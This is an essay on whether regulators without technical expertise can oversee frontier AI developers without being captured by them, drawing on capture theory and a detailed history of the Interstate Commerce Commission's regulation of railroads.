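# Whether Regulators Without Technical Expertise Can Govern Frontier AI Developers Without Being Captured

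## What regulatory capture is, and what a regulator can know about an AI developer

Regulatory capture occurs when a government body set up to restrain an industry comes to serve that industry instead. Scholars developed the idea by studying railroads, airlines, trucking and banks. In recent years people have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models and know far more about them than any government does. People disagree about whether a government without that knowledge can govern these companies without being captured.

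Suppose that Congress creates a commission of five lawyers to oversee one such company. The company is about to release a model and tells the commission that the model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, attaching a long report of its own tests. None of the five can rerun the tests or tell whether the testers asked the right questions. They could still cap the price of the service, require the company to sell to every customer on the same terms, or forbid landlords to screen tenants with the model. They could check compliance with those orders using invoices, contracts and complaints, which lawyers know how to read. They could also order the company to make the model safe, but their main evidence of compliance would be another report from the company.

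A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The state law *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An accountant can check the revenue, but the count of operations is in the company's own logs, which makes it harder for outsiders to verify. The legislature evidently saw this difficulty, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when proposing changes to the definitions, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

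The technical internals of a model are how the developer trains and secures it, what it can do, and how it behaves under test. External rules govern prices, access or uses, and a legislature can state them without mentioning those internals. One old example is a common carrier's duty to serve all comers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* describes this duty as a tool of fair treatment for all that survived the deregulation of American railroads in muted form.

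It is easier to write a rule that doesn't mention a model's internals than to enforce one without examining them. If a commission caps the price of a model, the developer can comply with the cap but quietly supply a weaker model under the same name. The invoice won't show the change, so someone has to measure what the model can do.

### Four kinds of expertise

Expertise includes several kinds of knowledge, and the five lawyers lack only some of them. They lack technical knowledge, such as how engineers train a model and how to design a test that reveals a hidden ability. They may also lack knowledge of the industry's economics, such as what computing costs, where the profit comes from and how a price cap would affect next year's investment. They do know law and procedure, so they can draft an order, take testimony under oath and write a decision that survives an appeal. A fourth kind is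 knowledge of the field where people use the product. A hospital pharmacist, for example, can tell what a wrong dose does to a patient without knowing how the model arrived at it.

Governments have appointed regulators with very different mixes of these. Writing for the Cato Institute, the historian Judge Glock traced the backgrounds of early federal commissioners. Of the 25 people appointed to the Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, between 1914 and 1935, 19 were lawyers and only six had worked in antitrust or written about it. By contrast, 11 of the 17 earliest members of the radio commissions of the late 1920s and 1930s had experience of radio and electronics. All six of the first appointees to the Securities and Exchange Commission had backgrounds in securities, which is knowledge of the business. Glock counted commissioners and not their staff, so his figures don't measure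 how much each agency as a whole could work out for itself. They do show that Congress and presidents have often deliberately put people without subject knowledge in charge.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts and legislators could not repeat an agency's technical reasoning, so they increasingly checked whether it kept a record, gave reasons and disclosed its evidence. When courts did review substance, they often asked only whether a conclusion was plausible. Judges have admitted that they struggle with technical questions. Brookings' *As technology races forward* quotes Justice Elena Kagan, in an internet case, as saying of the Supreme Court that "we really don't know about these things." Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, on a dispute over emissions, as saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

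A commission of lawyers would probably treat a frontier developer the same way. It would confirm that the company had written, published and followed a testing policy. California's statute already requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks. But Stevens was deferring to a public agency with scientists on its staff. A commission that doesn't understand a model, and has no other source of knowledge, can only defer to the company.

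### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the most carefully defended definition of capture. It defines capture as the process or result by which rules, as written or as applied, repeatedly turn away from the public interest and toward what the regulated firms want, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Under this definition, siding with a company is not by itself capture. The definition covers legislatures as well as agencies, and it doesn't specify a method, so campaign money, threats of lawsuits and a shared outlook between officials and executives can all qualify.

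Capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or if the policy and the agency were completely replaced. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without any. The degree depends on how much the public is harmed, not on the official's loyalty. Carpenter and Moss accept that a regulator could act wholly in the industry's service and still be only weakly captured, if the public benefited overall.

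People who find regulatory capture often recommend abolishing the rule. That advice suits strong capture of the older kind, in which incumbents use regulation to keep competitors out, but not what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which the industry aims to weaken or remove rules. They point to rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies exempted the banks and thrifts they supervised from state mortgage laws. If firms brought about such a change, further deregulation would give them more of what they wanted, and replacing the framework with a stricter one may be the better remedy.

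For AI, specialists seem to worry more about the corrosive kind of capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. A majority feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules. Most did not think that US policy was captured at the time.

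### Testing a charge of capture

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition into a three-part test, and anyone who alleges capture must meet all three parts. First, the accuser must say what the public interest is, specifically enough that someone else could refute the claim. Second, the accuser must show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Third, there must be evidence that the industry intentionally pursued this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

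Each part is hard to meet for AI. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what goals regulation should serve and got 14 answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees also named innovation, competitiveness, privacy and community empowerment, and a rule that serves one of these goals may well set back another. Someone who alleges capture without saying which goal regulation should serve can therefore make the charge against almost any rule.

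Because capture requires action and intent, it cannot be inferred, as it very often is, just from who profits from a regulation. Firms may profit through an official's mistake, through coincidence, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that a search for winners will always find some, because every regulation redistributes income. They also discuss a case from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, in which large textile firms met a federal limit on cotton dust and then stopped asking for changes to it. Viscusi presumed that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or wide public support would also have kept the rule in place.

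Requiring approval for new drugs can benefit both the public and incumbent companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, relays the economist Sam Peltzman's point that proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and that large established companies can bear the cost more easily than small innovators. This advantage is not evidence that the large companies wrote the rule.

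This standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may lead them to miss real cases. In their view, the American agency that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until Congress abolished it. Even there, they find industry action and intent hard to prove. Wei and colleagues require only a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers.

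Because capture requires intent, the five lawyers could be misled without being captured. Suppose the developer sincerely believes its own tests, the tests are wrong, and the commission approves the model because of them. Nobody meant to bend the rule, so this is ignorance rather than capture, but the public is no safer. The remedies do differ. Better information could cure the ignorance, but it may do little against a company that has noticed the commission's dependence and chooses what to show it.

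A current accusation of regulatory capture does not yet meet this test. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. The industry had acted, and it had a possible motive, since audits and delays could burden smaller rivals more. But the plan was still a proposal, so no policy had shifted, and a possible motive does not establish that Amodei meant to turn policy against the public. Sacks's accusation was therefore a prediction, which could still come true.

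### Why capture once looked inevitable

Much of the readiness to see capture everywhere goes back to the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the government's coercive power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. It usually prefers barriers to entry to cash, because new competitors would claim a share of the cash. Stigler's example was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Voters each lose only a little, so they have no good reason to study the matter. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies and wins few grateful voters. Parties need votes and money, and organized producers can deliver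 both, so on these assumptions the industry nearly always wins.

Later events counted against the strong version. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that within a few years Congress and the agencies deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and that businesses often fought costly new rules and lost. They also question Stigler's evidence. Stigler had found stricter weight limits on trucks in states with short rail hauls, where trucks competed most with railroads, and attributed this to the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and so less to fear from heavy trucks. In Peltzman's later version of the theory, the regulator balances the support of several groups, including consumers, instead of giving one industry everything.

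In Stigler's argument, it is voters who lack knowledge. The regulator's own expertise plays no part, an omission that matters a good deal for AI. On his account, a commission of brilliant engineers would serve the industry as faithfully as a commission of lawyers, because both would depend on the same politicians. Stigler concluded that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry. In the United States, that support now depends more directly on the president. Caputo recounts that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the ninety-year-old doctrine that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president.

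### The two claims

One side holds that government can constrain frontier developers from outside, by controlling prices, access and uses, without understanding how the models work. Sacks holds a related view: according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks product liability should discipline AI, rather than a system of government approval. Liability also works from outside, because a lawsuit begins with an injury rather than an inspection of the model. This side is right only if lawyers can write orders that cover the harms people most fear from AI, and can tell when a company has evaded those orders.

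The other side replies that a regulator who cannot check a company's claims will end up serving the company. For that to happen, the company must also notice and exploit the regulator's dependence, and the regulator must have no other source of knowledge, such as rival firms, customers, independent testers or its own staff. Both sides can cite the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator from 1887 to 1995, which began with few railroad experts and later became the standard example of a captured agency.

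## How the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railroads without railroad experts

A nineteenth-century railroad had to pay for its land, track and equipment whether or not it carried anything, so it would take almost any shipment that brought in more than the cost of moving it. Buck traces the main grievances of the period to this fact. Where several lines ran between the same cities, they undercut one another until none could pay its debts. They then formed pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue, but each member could gain by cheating, so the pools tended to collapse. The railroads also recovered their costs from customers who had no alternative, charging small shippers more than large ones and towns with one line more than cities with several.

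The states tried to stop this, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. Congress responded in early 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act, which created a commission of five people with six-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and nobody who worked for a railroad or held its stock or bonds could serve. According to *The Novice Administrative State* (Glock, 2022), a first draft required one commissioner with legal experience and one with railroad experience. The final Act did not require either.

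### What the commission had to know to apply each rule

The rule on published prices required the least knowledge to enforce. Every railroad had to print its tariff, or price list, in large type, keep copies at every station and file one with the commission. It had to give ten days' notice of an increase and could not legally charge anyone more or less than the printed price. A commissioner could check what a railroad had charged by comparing a shipper's bill with the tariff. Railroads priced freight by class, and Congress required the tariff to show the classes too, so a company could not quietly raise a price by moving a product into a more expensive class. The commission did not have to measure the service either, because merchants knew whether their freight had arrived.

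The rules against discrimination barred a railroad from charging one shipper more than another for the same service under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions," or giving any person, place or kind of traffic an "undue or unreasonable" advantage. To enforce them, the commission had to compare how the railroad treated each. Rebates were hard to detect because the railroad and the favored shipper both wanted to keep them secret, so the commission needed the company's books or a witness willing to talk.

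The short-haul rule barred a railroad from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that contained it. Anyone with a map and a tariff could spot an apparent violation. But Congress had also added the phrase about similar circumstances to this rule, and it let the commission grant exemptions "in special cases." To apply those parts, the commission had to understand why a railroad priced two trips differently.

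Pooling was illegal, and each day of a pool counted as a separate offense. Congress had already decided the economic question of whether pools did any good, so the commission only had to find a pooling agreement. Railroads had to file their contracts with one another, but a company that meant to break the law was unlikely to file the contract that proved it.

The duty to charge "reasonable and just" rates was much harder to apply, because Congress gave no formula. To show that a rate is too high, a regulator would ideally know what the trip costs, how much of the railroad's fixed costs that traffic should bear, and what return the investors deserve. Still, in May 1894, after complaints from merchants' bodies in Cincinnati and Chicago, the commission capped 96 rates at once, covering six classes of freight from two cities to eight southern towns. First-class goods from Cincinnati to Atlanta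 could cost no more than 86 cents per hundred pounds. In the record of *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* (1897), the commission's lawyers said that the evidence had come from businessmen in various trades and from some railroad men.

Complaints were an important source of knowledge for the commission. Any person, company, farmers' society or town could file one, even without having lost money. The railroad had to answer, and if it did not satisfy the complaint, the commission investigated, wrote down its findings and could order the company to stop or to pay. The commission could also open inquiries on its own motion. The Congressional Research Service's *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (2024) dates this power to 1910, but it is already in section 13 of the 1887 Act. The commission could demand books, contracts and testimony, and it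 could require annual reports on each railroad's debts, wages, costs and earnings. Shippers knew their own trades well and had good reason to compare prices, so they did much of the work of finding abuses. But relying on complaints from shippers only helps with injuries that they notice.

### Commissioners who learned on the job

Glock compiled the backgrounds of all 43 people appointed to the ICC between 1887 and 1935. Of the 43, 30 were lawyers, seven had been judges, seven came from universities, and 15 had held elective office or worked for a party organization. Only 22 had experience of railroads, even by a generous definition that included anyone who had worked for a railroad or written about railroad issues. (He calls this "any experience" in the 2022 article and "any substantial experience" in a shorter version, *The Origins of the Novice Administrative State* (2023).) For 14 of the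 22, the most important experience was in a state or federal railroad agency. Many of the others had been railroad employees, from brakemen to vice presidents.

The first appointments were openly political. President Grover Cleveland chose William Morrison, a former congressman from Illinois, under pressure from his party. Senator Shelby Cullom, who had introduced the bill that created the ICC, complained that Morrison "knows nothing about the subject whatever." Cleveland also offered a seat to the best man at his wedding, who declined. Augustus Schoonmaker, a former state senator, took the seat instead and told the president, "I know not widely railway issues." The first chairman, Thomas Cooley, was a distinguished legal scholar who had written about railroads and run a bankrupt one for a few months, but most of his work was on other subjects.

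Glock argues that the ICC's founders wanted a replacement for juries, whereas historians have usually described such commissions as an attempt to bring experts into government. Glock quotes Richard McCormick, who called commissions of "impartial experts" the most distinctive governmental achievement of the Progressive reform movement of the decades around 1900.

Under the Seventh Amendment, juries decide the facts in most federal suits for damages, and lawyers treated the reasonableness of a rate as a question of fact. One jury could condemn a rate that another had approved. Many lawyers also thought juries were prejudiced against railroads. Congress bypassed juries by making the commission's findings prima facie evidence, meaning a court would accept them unless the railroad proved otherwise. If a railroad disobeyed an order, the case went to a court of equity, where a judge sits without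 a jury and can require a company to change its conduct. Customers could instead sue for damages in federal court, but in 1907 the Supreme Court barred such suits over whether a rate was reasonable.

On this view, a commissioner's advantage over a juror was time, because a jury went home after one case while a commissioner could spend six years on the same subject. As the railroad attorney Walker Hines put it, "men become good commissioners by being commissioners." Cooley doubted that there was much expertise to hire. He wrote in 1883 that "no expert fully masters" railroad questions, and that one year's wisdom turned out to be folly the next.

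The appointments alone don't prove Glock's thesis. Presidents often give jobs to political friends, including jobs that a legislature meant for specialists, so the list may reflect Cleveland's preferences more than Congress's intent. The congressional debates are better evidence. Supporters of the ICC complained repeatedly about the inconsistency of juries, and Representative John D. Long praised the Massachusetts commission because it had succeeded with "men from the ordinary walks of life." Congress was also able to get scientists when it wanted them. In 1884 it set up the Bureau of Animal Industry as an ordinary office in the Agriculture Department, and the bureau's first chief, a doctor of veterinary medicine, stayed for 21 years.

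Still, the older view is partly right. A supporter of the Federal Trade Commission told the House that the ICC had "created its trained experts to get the facts." He meant people the commission had trained, whereas Glock's figures cover only the commissioners. The ICC's founders seem to have wanted amateurs to decide cases with help from a staff that would come to know the railroads well. Some commissioners had also learned about railroads at earlier public agencies, so not all of their knowledge came from the industry.

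### The decisions of 1896 and 1897

The commission's early trouble in court came mostly from the limits of its legal power and had little to do with its members' ignorance of railroads. In *Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1896), the Supreme Court found nothing in the Act that gave the commission power to fix rates. The commission claimed that power again the next year to defend the 96 rates it had capped. Its lawyers argued that nobody can call a rate unreasonable without deciding what a reasonable one would be, and that merely ordering a railroad to be reasonable would amount to "a moral lecture."

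In May 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set future railroad rates. The justices held that judging whether a past rate was reasonable is a judicial act, but prescribing a future rate is a legislative one, and Congress had not given the Commission that power. They quoted the laws of Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and other states, which expressly told their commissions to set rates. Because the Commission lost for lack of legal authority, it would have lost even if all its members had been railroad economists. After the ruling, a railroad that lost a case could lower its rate by a few cents and wait for the next complaint.

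Later that year the Supreme Court took up the short-haul rule in a case from Alabama. Merchants in Troy had complained that they paid more for freight than merchants in Montgomery, although Troy was nearer. The railroads replied that Montgomery had more railroads and a river open to boats all year, which forced their prices down. The Court agreed that competition could make the circumstances of two trips dissimilar, and held that a railroad did not need the commission's permission before charging more for the shorter one. The commission was partly responsible for this outcome, because Cooley had written in an earlier case that a railroad could judge the circumstances for itself, at its own risk.

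After this decision, the commission could no longer enforce the short-haul rule with only a map and a tariff. It had to show that competition did not explain the difference in price, a subject the railroads knew much more about. The justices also wrote that once circumstances differed, the railroads were "better fitted to adjust their rates" than courts or commissions, because the facts were too many and changed too fast. But they added that competition would not excuse every difference, and that the commission and the courts could still review the result.

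The railroads also had an advantage in court, where judges could hear evidence that the commission had never seen. In the Troy case, the trial court heard new testimony and remarked that this was "not the case as it was made before the Commission." In the rate case, the commission's lawyers accused the railroads of planning to "lie by, as their custom had been," and withhold evidence until they reached court. The lawyers said that the Supreme Court had criticized the same practice in 1896. If the lawyers were right, the commission often decided cases on a record that the railroads had deliberately left incomplete.

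Buck adds a third decision from 1897, which made it harder for the commission to supervise pools. In a dissent that year, Justice John Marshall Harlan said the Court had left the commission without "authority to do anything of an effective character." The ICC won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to an encyclopedia entry on the two main cases, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

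### New powers and new sources of information

Congress had started to restore the commission's access to information before these defeats. In 1893 it passed a law requiring witnesses to testify even if their answers would incriminate them, and protecting them from prosecution in return. The Elkins Act of 1903 strengthened the ban on rebates and made the published tariffs easier to enforce.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 reversed the Court's ruling on rates. When a customer complained and the commission found a rate unreasonable, it could now set a maximum for the future. To do that well, it had to compare one railroad's costs with another's. In 1887 Congress had let the commission prescribe a uniform system of accounts, if it thought one practicable. The Hepburn Act went further and let the commission dictate the form of the accounts, forbid railroads to keep any others, and send examiners to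 inspect them, which was work an accountant could do without knowing how to run a train.

Meanwhile, the courts had become more deferential to the ICC. Glock notes that in 1907 the Supreme Court described the ICC as "informed by experience," and that by 1912 the Court said judges would check only whether substantial evidence supported an order. Courts had long treated jury verdicts in much the same way. A railroad that withheld its best evidence from the ICC to present it in court now risked losing the benefit of it, because the judge might never weigh it.

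The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 allowed the commission to suspend a rate increase for up to ten months while it investigated. Until then, a railroad could collect a higher rate while the commission struggled to understand it, but now a slow investigation cost the railroad money. According to Buck, by 1920 a railroad also had to prove that a change in its rates was reasonable. Both changes helped the commission, which knew less than the railroads, by giving them a reason to explain themselves.

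The commission still needed an independent estimate of what each railroad's property was worth, because the Supreme Court had held that a rate could be so low that it amounted to taking that property. The annual reports required in 1887 included the property's cost and value, but the railroads supplied those figures themselves. In the Valuation Act of 1913, Congress told the commission to "investigate, ascertain, and report the value of all the property" that each railroad owned. This meant sending people to assess the track, bridges, stations and locomotives, work for which lawyers seemed poorly suited.

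The size of the staff suggests how much this knowledge cost. The Congressional Research Service gives these figures for selected years:

| Year | ICC employees |
|---|---|
| 1898 | 142 |
| 1904 | 147 |
| 1907 | 279 |
| 1912 | 773 |
| 1916 | 2,243 |

The figures aren't divided by task, but valuation probably explains much of the jump after 1912. By then the ICC had railroad experts, even if most of its commissioners were still lawyers. It had begun with rules that people could check on paper, and as Congress asked it to decide what prices should be, it had to build its own technical knowledge.

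### Railroad safety

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railroads to fit their cars with automatic couplers and with brakes that worked along the whole train. With automatic couplers, workers no longer had to stand between cars to join them. The ICC supervised inspections and referred violations to federal prosecutors.

The ICC could use tariffs and invoices as evidence in rate cases, but to find out whether a freight car had a working coupler, someone had to go to the rail yard and look. The inspector did not need to be an engineer, because Congress had already chosen the equipment and a person with modest training could see whether a car had it and whether it worked. The greater difficulty was having too few inspectors. The rail network had reached 163,597 miles by 1890, and in 1898 the ICC had 142 employees for all of its duties, so its inspectors could have seen only a small share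 of the cars.

The ICC needed technical inspectors to enforce the Locomotive Boiler Inspection Act of 1911, though it did not need them for published tariffs or couplers. A boiler can look sound from the outside shortly before it explodes, so an inspector has to know how boilers fail and where to look for early signs. Congress had faced the same problem with steamboats and had created a board of inspectors for them in 1852. The commissioners themselves did not need technical expertise, because they could weigh an inspector's testimony much as a judge would.

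Lawyers could do the work when Congress had named something an outsider could observe, such as a printed price or a piece of equipment, but it took engineers when Congress had asked for a result that someone had to measure or predict. This division did not neatly match the one between rates and safety, since checking a coupler was easier than deciding whether a rate was reasonable. A frontier model is more like a boiler than a coupler, because nobody can tell what it might do by looking at it from outside.

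### From policing railroads to managing them

After the federal government ran the railroads during the First World War, Congress gave the ICC a much larger job. The Transportation Act of 1920 let it set minimum rates as well as maximum ones and control whether a railroad could enter or leave a market. The ICC also had to draw up a plan for merging the railroads into a few large systems, and it had to set rates that would earn them a fair return on their property. The economist Roger Noll, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, contrasted the fairly specific prohibitions of 1887 with this "very general, unspecified authority to manage an industry." Setting a minimum rate requires predicting how it will affect investment, competitors and customers, which is much harder than comparing a bill with a tariff.

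In 1935 Congress extended the ICC's authority to trucks and buses. According to Stone and Landry's *Sunsetting the ICC*, the commission regulated every form of domestic transport except aviation by the mid-1970s. Congress then took its powers away in stages. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 deregulated much of the railroad business, and by 1993 the commission's staff had fallen to 647. At the end of 1995 Congress abolished the commission and gave its remaining duties to a smaller body, the Surface Transportation Board.

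## Whether the railroads captured the commission

By the time the ICC closed, scholars had been accusing it of serving the railroads for more than forty years. Some thought it had really opposed the railroads at first and begun serving them after the First World War, while others thought it had served them from the beginning. Congress gave the commission very different powers at different times, so the charge may be true of only some periods.

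### The case for capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became U.S. attorney general the next year, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the commission's abolition. He predicted that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people," a phrase that *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) quotes as far-sighted. Olney thought the courts had left the commission little real power, so it could satisfy the public's demand for supervision without burdening the railroads much. He also expected commissioners to take the railroads' view more readily as the commission grew older. On this theory, capture would come from long acquaintance with the industry rather than from ignorance of it. But the letter shows only what one lawyer predicted and hoped for. We would need other evidence to know whether the railroads followed his advice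 or whether the commissioners behaved as he expected.

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, believed that an agency survives only if its political supporters outweigh its opponents. Until the First World War the ICC's supporters were farmers and shippers. Then cities grew and farmers lost influence, shippers lost interest because the commission had ended the worst discrimination, and the White House passed to presidents with little appetite for restraining business. The commission turned to the railroads for support. According to Huntington, it paid them back with higher rates, tolerance of price-fixing, and control over trucks and barges. (Marasmus is a wasting disease. He thought that the commission was dying of its attachment to a declining industry.)

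Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), generalized a similar story into a life cycle of agencies. In his account, a commission is created after a long public campaign and spends its youth fighting an industry that often outmatches it. Once the public stops paying attention, the commission enters a maturity in which it cares mainly about the industry's health. Revell (2000), in *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy*, quotes Bernstein's view that in the ICC of the 1920s "vitality and independence have petered out." Bernstein called the ICC the most obvious illustration of the mature stage, so his life cycle isn't independent evidence that the railroads captured the commission.

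Two books from 1965 dated the capture earlier, to the commission's creation in 1887. In *Railroads and Regulation*, Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation because their pools kept collapsing and they preferred one federal regulator to many hostile states. In *The Economic Effects of Regulation*, Paul MacAvoy studied the cartels among the lines between Chicago and the East Coast and argued that the ICC had strengthened them. Secret price cuts are the main threat to a cartel, and a law requiring every railroad to publish its prices and give notice of changes helps cartel members catch cheats.

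Historians often call Kolko and MacAvoy revisionists because they overturned the older story in which Congress protected the public from the railroads. In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, Novak (2014) uses the same word for his criticism of the capture idea. He dates that idea to the years soon after the Second World War and argues that it rests on a short and outdated history of American regulation. Earlier reformers did not use the word "capture," but they knew that private interests corrupt governments, and they designed many regulations to limit that influence. This is a good reason not to treat the ICC as typical of all agencies, but it doesn't settle how the ICC behaved, since an agency can end up serving the interests its founders feared.

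### 1887 to 1905: who wanted the law

Kolko's account holds only if the railroads wanted something like the Act that Congress passed. Edward Purcell, in *Ideas and Interests* (1967), replied that merchants, manufacturers and other businessmen had also campaigned for regulation to protect their own positions, and that no single group controlled the result. Stephen Skowronek, in *Building a New American State* (1982), argued that Congress satisfied rival groups by putting their contradictory demands into one law and leaving the commission and the courts to sort them out.

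The votes in Congress also count against Kolko. In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1993) analyzed House votes on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887. They placed each member on a scale computed from votes on all subjects, which in practice measured how often the member sided with southern Democrats. In July 1886 the House voted 134 to 104 for a bill by John Reagan of Texas over a milder one by Senator Cullom. Members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill 57 to 4, and it would have lost without them. A member's position on the scale predicted these votes better than railroad investment and farmland values in the member's district did. Economic interests may still have mattered, because southern hostility to eastern business extended to disputes over gold and silver as well as railroads, and Poole and Rosenthal accept that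 these broad loyalties had economic roots.

The final Act was a compromise between the two bills. The railroads preferred a commission to rules that the courts would enforce directly, and they got one. But the Act also banned pooling and included a short-haul rule, both of which the railroads had opposed, although Congress allowed exceptions to the short-haul rule. The ban on pooling makes it unlikely that the railroads wrote the law to protect their cartels. In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast concluded that the Act benefited both the railroads and other groups, especially shippers on short routes.

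### How the short-haul rule could help a railroad

*The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) showed that the short-haul rule, which looks like a restraint on the railroads, could raise their profits even if they never agreed to fix prices. A simplified version of the paper's model shows how.

Suppose two railroads have no running costs. Each has a monopoly on its own short route, where it sells 10 − p units of transport at a price of p. They also compete on one long route, where customers buy 12 − p units in total. On the long route, each railroad decides how much freight to carry, taking the other's amount as given, and the price then settles at the level where customers buy the combined amount.

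Without the rule, each railroad charges 5 on its short route, sells 5 units and earns 25, the most it can get there. On the long route, each carries 4 units at a price of 12 − 8 = 4 and earns 16, for a total profit of 41 per railroad. The rule forbids these prices because the short-route price of 5 is higher than the long-route price of 4.

Under the rule, the short price cannot be higher than the long price. If a railroad carries more freight on the long route, the long price falls and the railroad must cut its short price too. Each railroad therefore has a new reason to carry less on the long route. If a railroad carries q units on that route and charges p on both routes, its profit is p × q on the long route plus p × (10 − p) on the short one. Its profit is highest when 3p − q = 10, and because both railroads choose the same q, the long price is 12 − 2q. Solving the two equations gives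 q = 3.71 and p = 4.57. Each railroad loses about 0.2 on its short route, because a small cut from the monopoly price costs very little, but gains about 1.0 on the long route, because the rule has weakened competition there. Its total profit rises to 41.8.

If the short route is more valuable, with demand of 18 − p, the same rule hurts the railroads. The short price must fall from 9 to 6.86, which costs each railroad about 4.6. The long price also rises to 6.86, above the 6 a cartel would choose, and brings in only about 1.6 more.

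| Demand on the short route | Short-haul rule | Short price | Long price | Profit per railroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − p | No | 5 | 4 | 41 |
| 10 − p | Yes | 4.57 | 4.57 | 41.8 |
| 18 − p | No | 9 | 4 | 97 |
| 18 − p | Yes | 6.86 | 6.86 | 94.0 |

Customers on the short route gain in both cases, and customers on the long route pay more. If the railroads already competed so hard that neither could affect the price on the long route, the rule would only reduce the price on the short one. The same rule can therefore help or hurt the company it restrains, depending on demand and on how hard the companies compete. The printed tariffs a commissioner used to enforce the rule did not directly show demand or the strength of competition.

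### What investors expected

Gilligan and colleagues used stock prices to find out which case applied. If investors expected regulation to raise a company's profits, its shares should have risen when regulation became more likely. They took monthly data from 1884 to 1888 for six portfolios, one of coal companies, which shipped over short routes, and five of railroads. After allowing for the general stock market, prices, industrial output and bank activity, they looked for unusual returns in two periods. The first was October and November 1886, around the Supreme Court's ruling against state regulation of interstate journeys. The second was April and May 1887, when the new commission began to interpret the short-haul rule. The 1987 working paper reports these unusual returns, in percent:

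| Portfolio | Autumn 1886 | Spring 1887 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal companies | 9.1 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Chicago to East Coast railroads | 3.3 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Iowa railroads | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Southern railroads | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Western railroads | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Railroads with mostly short routes | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The paper's text gives 13.1 for the southern railroads, but that looks like a misprint because the two parts add up to 10.1, which fits the paper's average for all six portfolios. Only the combined gains for the coal companies, the Chicago to East Coast railroads and the southern railroads were large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence.

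*The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), the published version, changed an important part of this account. It still found that the approach of the law had helped both railroads and shippers. But it also found that the commission's early rulings on the short-haul rule had taken away some of the railroads' gains, which did not fit the idea that the rule was an important part of early regulation. So the gains in the spring 1887 column, which make up most of the 11.0 for the Chicago to East Coast railroads, are not safe to rely on. The autumn gains fit the published finding better. If investors had hoped for a friendly commission, its first decisions seem to have disappointed them.

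*Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager, 1989) found stronger support for Kolko and MacAvoy. Railroad shares rose significantly when the Act passed and fell in the 1890s when the courts restricted the commission, as if investors thought the commission helped railroads.

All of these results call for caution. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tested twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that such studies have surprisingly little ability to detect an effect, because investors usually anticipate the news. Investors may well have done so here. Poole and Rosenthal concluded from the debates in Congress that it was clear even before the Supreme Court's ruling that some railroad law would pass. The ruling also freed railroads from state control of interstate rates, so their shares might have risen that autumn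 even if investors expected nothing from Congress.

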